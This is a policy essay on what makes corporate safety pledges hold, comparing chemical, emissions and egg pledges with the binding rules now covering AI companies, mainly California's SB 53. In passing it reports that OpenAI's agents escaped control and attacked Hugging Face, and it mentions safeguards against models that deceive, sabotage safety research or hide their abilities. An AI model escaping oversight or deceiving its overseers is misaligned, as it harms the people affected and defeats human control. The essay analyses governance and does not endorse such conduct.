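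If a leader's convictions are about outcomes, the advocate should expect those convictions to change with rivals' behavior, and should ask at the start what a rival would have to do for the company to abandon its promise. Mowshowitz is more hopeful about a company that takes a stand now than one that says it will later. An advocate could therefore ask for a decision about a model the company is currently training, while the executive who cares is still in charge.

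Longer promises should be judged by whether someone else at the company would defend them. OpenAI's alignment team needed a computing budget in fixed quarterly amounts and a director with a duty to ask about it, because Sutskever could lose his position and did. A request for a pause could start with 14 days. The pause would begin automatically when the company cannot rule out a critical danger, and the board's safety committee would have to approve any restart and publish its reasons. That is much less than Anthropic promised in 2023, but OpenAI has already shown that a company under financial pressure can do about that much. The committee would have to decide again for each further 14 days.

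## What makes a corporate pledge hold

AI companies have made safety pledges for only about three years, too short a time to learn which kinds last. Chemical makers, airlines and food companies have longer records. Researchers who study those records look for *decoupling*, which means adopting a policy on paper while practice stays the same. A company may decouple on purpose, or its managers may sincerely adopt a policy but never act on it. Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened.

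### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check. In the program's first decade, the association expelled no company for falling short.

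King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, based on how small a spill requires emergency action, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

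Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join the program. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the program did harm is weak. But none of their analyses showed that it helped.

The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and therefore looked dirtier than they were.

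By 2002 the industry had replaced the program's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of whether members comply.

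American nuclear power companies had both kinds of help. Joseph Rees, who studied their self-regulation in detail, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The industry's own institute assessed plants and could pass its findings to the federal regulator. It passed them on twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The AI industry also has few leading companies, but regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear operators, while AI developers fear losing their position within weeks.

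### Emissions targets, eggs and air pollution

A pledge can disappear even if it has a numerical target and a deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their carbon emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31 percent) disappeared. The remaining 633 apparently met theirs. That is a better record than skeptics of voluntary pledges might expect, though a company can choose a target it was going to meet anyway.

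Finnair, Finland's national airline, had one of the targets that vanished. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements did not mention the old target. The company had instead promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to the Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, only three had the failure reported in the press. Jiang and colleagues also found no significant reaction from investors and no change in the companies' environmental scores. Yet companies had received better press and better scores when they announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from making a promise and face almost no penalty for breaking it.

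Food companies kept more of their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups, reported in 2023 that companies had fulfilled 89 percent of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2022. Its members had campaigned for many of these pledges, so they had an interest in reporting a high figure. Several American states had also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, which would have forced some companies to change without a pledge. Still, the companies knew that the groups that had won the promises would check on them and could campaign again.

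Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had told regulators that they would police their own compliance. They were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were less likely to follow through. Frequent inspection seems to help a company keep its word, but threats may not, because a company that commits only to escape a penalty may do as little as it can.

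| Pledge | Measurable result | Date | Outside check | Cost of failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | No | No | No | None in practice | Members improved no faster than others |
| Emissions targets for 2020 | Yes | Yes | Little press attention | None found | 633 apparently met, 88 missed, 320 vanished |
| Cage-free eggs due by 2022 | Yes | Yes | Campaign groups | Another campaign | 89% met |

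These pledges differ in many other ways, including how much they cost to keep, so the table cannot show how much each condition contributes.

### Applying the conditions to AI

A *measurable action* is harder to define for AI than for eggs, because a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may not next year. A company could keep a promise to run a particular test long after the test had become useless. Promises about the company's own conduct stay meaningful for longer. If Google promises that nobody outside the company will use a new model before its safety report is public, the promise means the same thing whatever the model can do.

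A deadline set by calendar date can also become outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. An audit due a year after the March release would have examined a model that many customers had stopped using. If a commitment applies to each model, an advocate should tie its deadline to an event, such as a release or the start of a training run. A calendar date still suits one-time actions, such as hiring an auditor.

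AI pledges need an *outside checker* as much as chemical pledges did, but AI lacks the kind of data that made the chemical study possible. King and Lenox could compare plants only because federal law made companies report their emissions every year in the same form. They argue that the checker must be independent and well informed. AI models change every few months, so a yearly visit would be too infrequent. Evaluators who work inside the company all year would keep up better, if they can publish what they find.

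The *cost of failure* must be large relative to what a company gains by breaking its word. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small, since OpenAI takes in that much in about 20 minutes at its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. A lawsuit can hurt a company more than the fine, because it may force the company to hand over internal documents and can worry customers and staff. Short and Toffel's results suggest that regular inspection would probably do more to keep companies to their pledges than a larger fine that officials rarely impose.

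### What binds AI companies in December 2026

Each of the legal means of holding an AI company to its word makes something different binding.

| Means | What becomes binding | Who enforces it | Can the company rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company's own framework, honest statements, reports to the state | State attorney general | The framework, yes, if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days |
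| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general | The framework, yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A duty to assess and reduce severe risks | EU AI Office | The framework, yes, but not the duty |
| Deception law | Statements to the public | State attorneys general, Federal Trade Commission | Yes, but it remains liable for what it said before |
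| OpenAI's agreements with two states | Nonprofit control and rules for safety decisions | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Not alone |
| Contracts | Whatever the parties agree | The other party | Not alone |

*California SB 53* (2025) requires each company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and risks from using its own models internally, but sets no minimum for any of them. On outside assessment, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a commitment it could meet without consulting anyone.

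The act also imposes duties that companies cannot write for themselves. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

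Under SB 53, a late report like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal. Google might still have had an argument, because it called that release experimental, and the act's definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

A serious incident can also fall outside California's SB 53. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt. The act did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act after the governor vetoed his stricter bill, called the gap a mistake. The legislature had weakened the act after lobbying by the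 technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law's basic approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design safeguards and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. The report accepts that California still has to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

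New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, and AEI describes both as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York will give companies 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $3 million for a repeated violation. It is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

The European Union goes further than California because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. If a company rewrites its framework, the AI Office can still find that the new version falls short of the act. California's attorney general mostly compares a company's conduct with what the company wrote. European officials can also review technical documents that the public never sees. OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU code, so an advocate with a complaint about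 OpenAI in Europe should also write to the subsidiary's board.

*Deception law* covers promises that companies leave out of their legal documents. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, alleging that the company had used deceptive practices in launching ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings (Faegre Drinker, 2026). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests were under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Its cover page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

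These are allegations, and neither case has produced a ruling on OpenAI's safety promises. Deception law is also better suited to false claims about what a company does now than to changes of plan. If a company sincerely promises to pause and later announces that it won't, a court may find that it never deceived anyone.

*OpenAI's agreements* with California and Delaware are harder for it to escape. The two attorneys general reviewed its restructuring and let it proceed in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. In safety and security decisions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. OpenAI must also keep publishing its 2018 charter, so the marchers who cite the charter's promise to stop competing have a firmer basis than before, though it is unclear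 whether anyone could make the company keep that promise.

Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that had opposed the restructuring, checked all 20 concessions in September. It judged that OpenAI was complying with five and presumed that it was complying with another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed three as potential violations, including the rule on safety decisions. The other four were uncertain, partly met or not yet due. The campaign is hardly neutral, but it gave OpenAI credit where it found evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, had testified in May that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model and that nobody pushed back.

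The committee consists of part-time board members, and the campaign found no sign that it has its own staff. An advocate could ask OpenAI to publish the committee's budget and staff size. The agreements already require the business to give the nonprofit reasonable resources, so OpenAI would find it hard to call the request irrelevant.

*Contracts* bind only the parties, and the public often cannot read them. But a large customer can make a voluntary framework enforceable by requiring its supplier to follow the version in force on the day they sign. A hospital group, for instance, could ask for notice before the supplier weakens the framework and for the right to leave without penalty, which it could use without proving a violation in court. Customers can also seek weaker commitments, as the Pentagon did when it pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use.

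### The first complaint under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first public accusation that a company had violated it came about five weeks later. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project accused the company of skipping this step. OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

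OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. In that report, it explained that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal safety advisers that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

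The critics were not satisfied. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

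The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed", and no public finding or penalty appears to have followed. The office subpoenaed OpenAI that month, but as part of its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

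The office's silence leaves companies unsure how strictly California will interpret an unclear rule, and it doesn't mean that the office accepted OpenAI's reading. Until a court decides, a company that writes vaguely has a defense that a precise company lacks. OpenAI may have had an even simpler option under the act, which gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its framework. It could apparently have narrowed the rule on the day of the release and told the public a month later.

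### Do enforceable promises make companies promise less?

Less than four months after the complaint, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its compliance document under California law. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the new framework was designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that the Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had made a similar division before SB 53 took effect, writing a separate compliance framework for the law and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy".

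OpenAI's binding document is weaker than its Preparedness Framework in several ways. It leaves out the Framework's rule that development must stop when a model reaches the "Critical" level, and it mostly covers released models, while the Framework also covers models in internal use. When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, it was therefore following a rule that California probably could not have enforced through SB 53. Likewise, when Anthropic withdrew in February its general promise to pause, it changed its voluntary policy, not its compliance framework.

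The companies have a reasonable explanation for keeping two documents, which is that they may want to act on dangers outside the law's definitions of catastrophic risk and frontier models. OpenAI also made the split about nine weeks before EU enforcement began, so it would have needed a new document then even if nobody had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company that expects to be sued over its promises also has an obvious reason to put the demanding ones in a separate document.

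So far the law seems to have moved promises between documents more than it has reduced them. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework and at least partly followed it in August. The binding document also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires companies to address and which OpenAI had stopped tracking in the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But nobody can know what the companies would have promised by now without the law.

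A smaller promise can be worth more if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a company would voluntarily promise eight weeks of outside testing before each release, but has a 40 percent chance of keeping that promise and would otherwise do no testing. The promise would produce 3.2 weeks of testing on average. If the company would accept only four weeks as a binding duty but had a 90 percent chance of complying, the average would be 3.6 weeks. With three binding weeks, the average would fall to 2.7, and the voluntary promise would be better. At these odds, binding terms produce more testing on average if they require more than about 44 percent (0.4 divided by 0.9) of what the company would promise voluntarily.

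Companies also have less reason to keep their promises modest when a law binds their rivals too. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the act by requiring companies to monitor models during development, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI's lead, but that the safeguards might be needed anyway.

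An advocate could ask every large developer to copy one of its voluntary rules into the framework that California enforces, and to announce any weakening 30 days before it takes effect instead of 30 days after. The rule would differ by company. OpenAI's could be its commitment to halt at the "Critical" level, and Anthropic's could be its promise to delay a highly capable model while the company is clearly ahead. Both companies have already published these rules as policy, so one that refused would have to explain why the public should rely on a promise that it won't let the state enforce.
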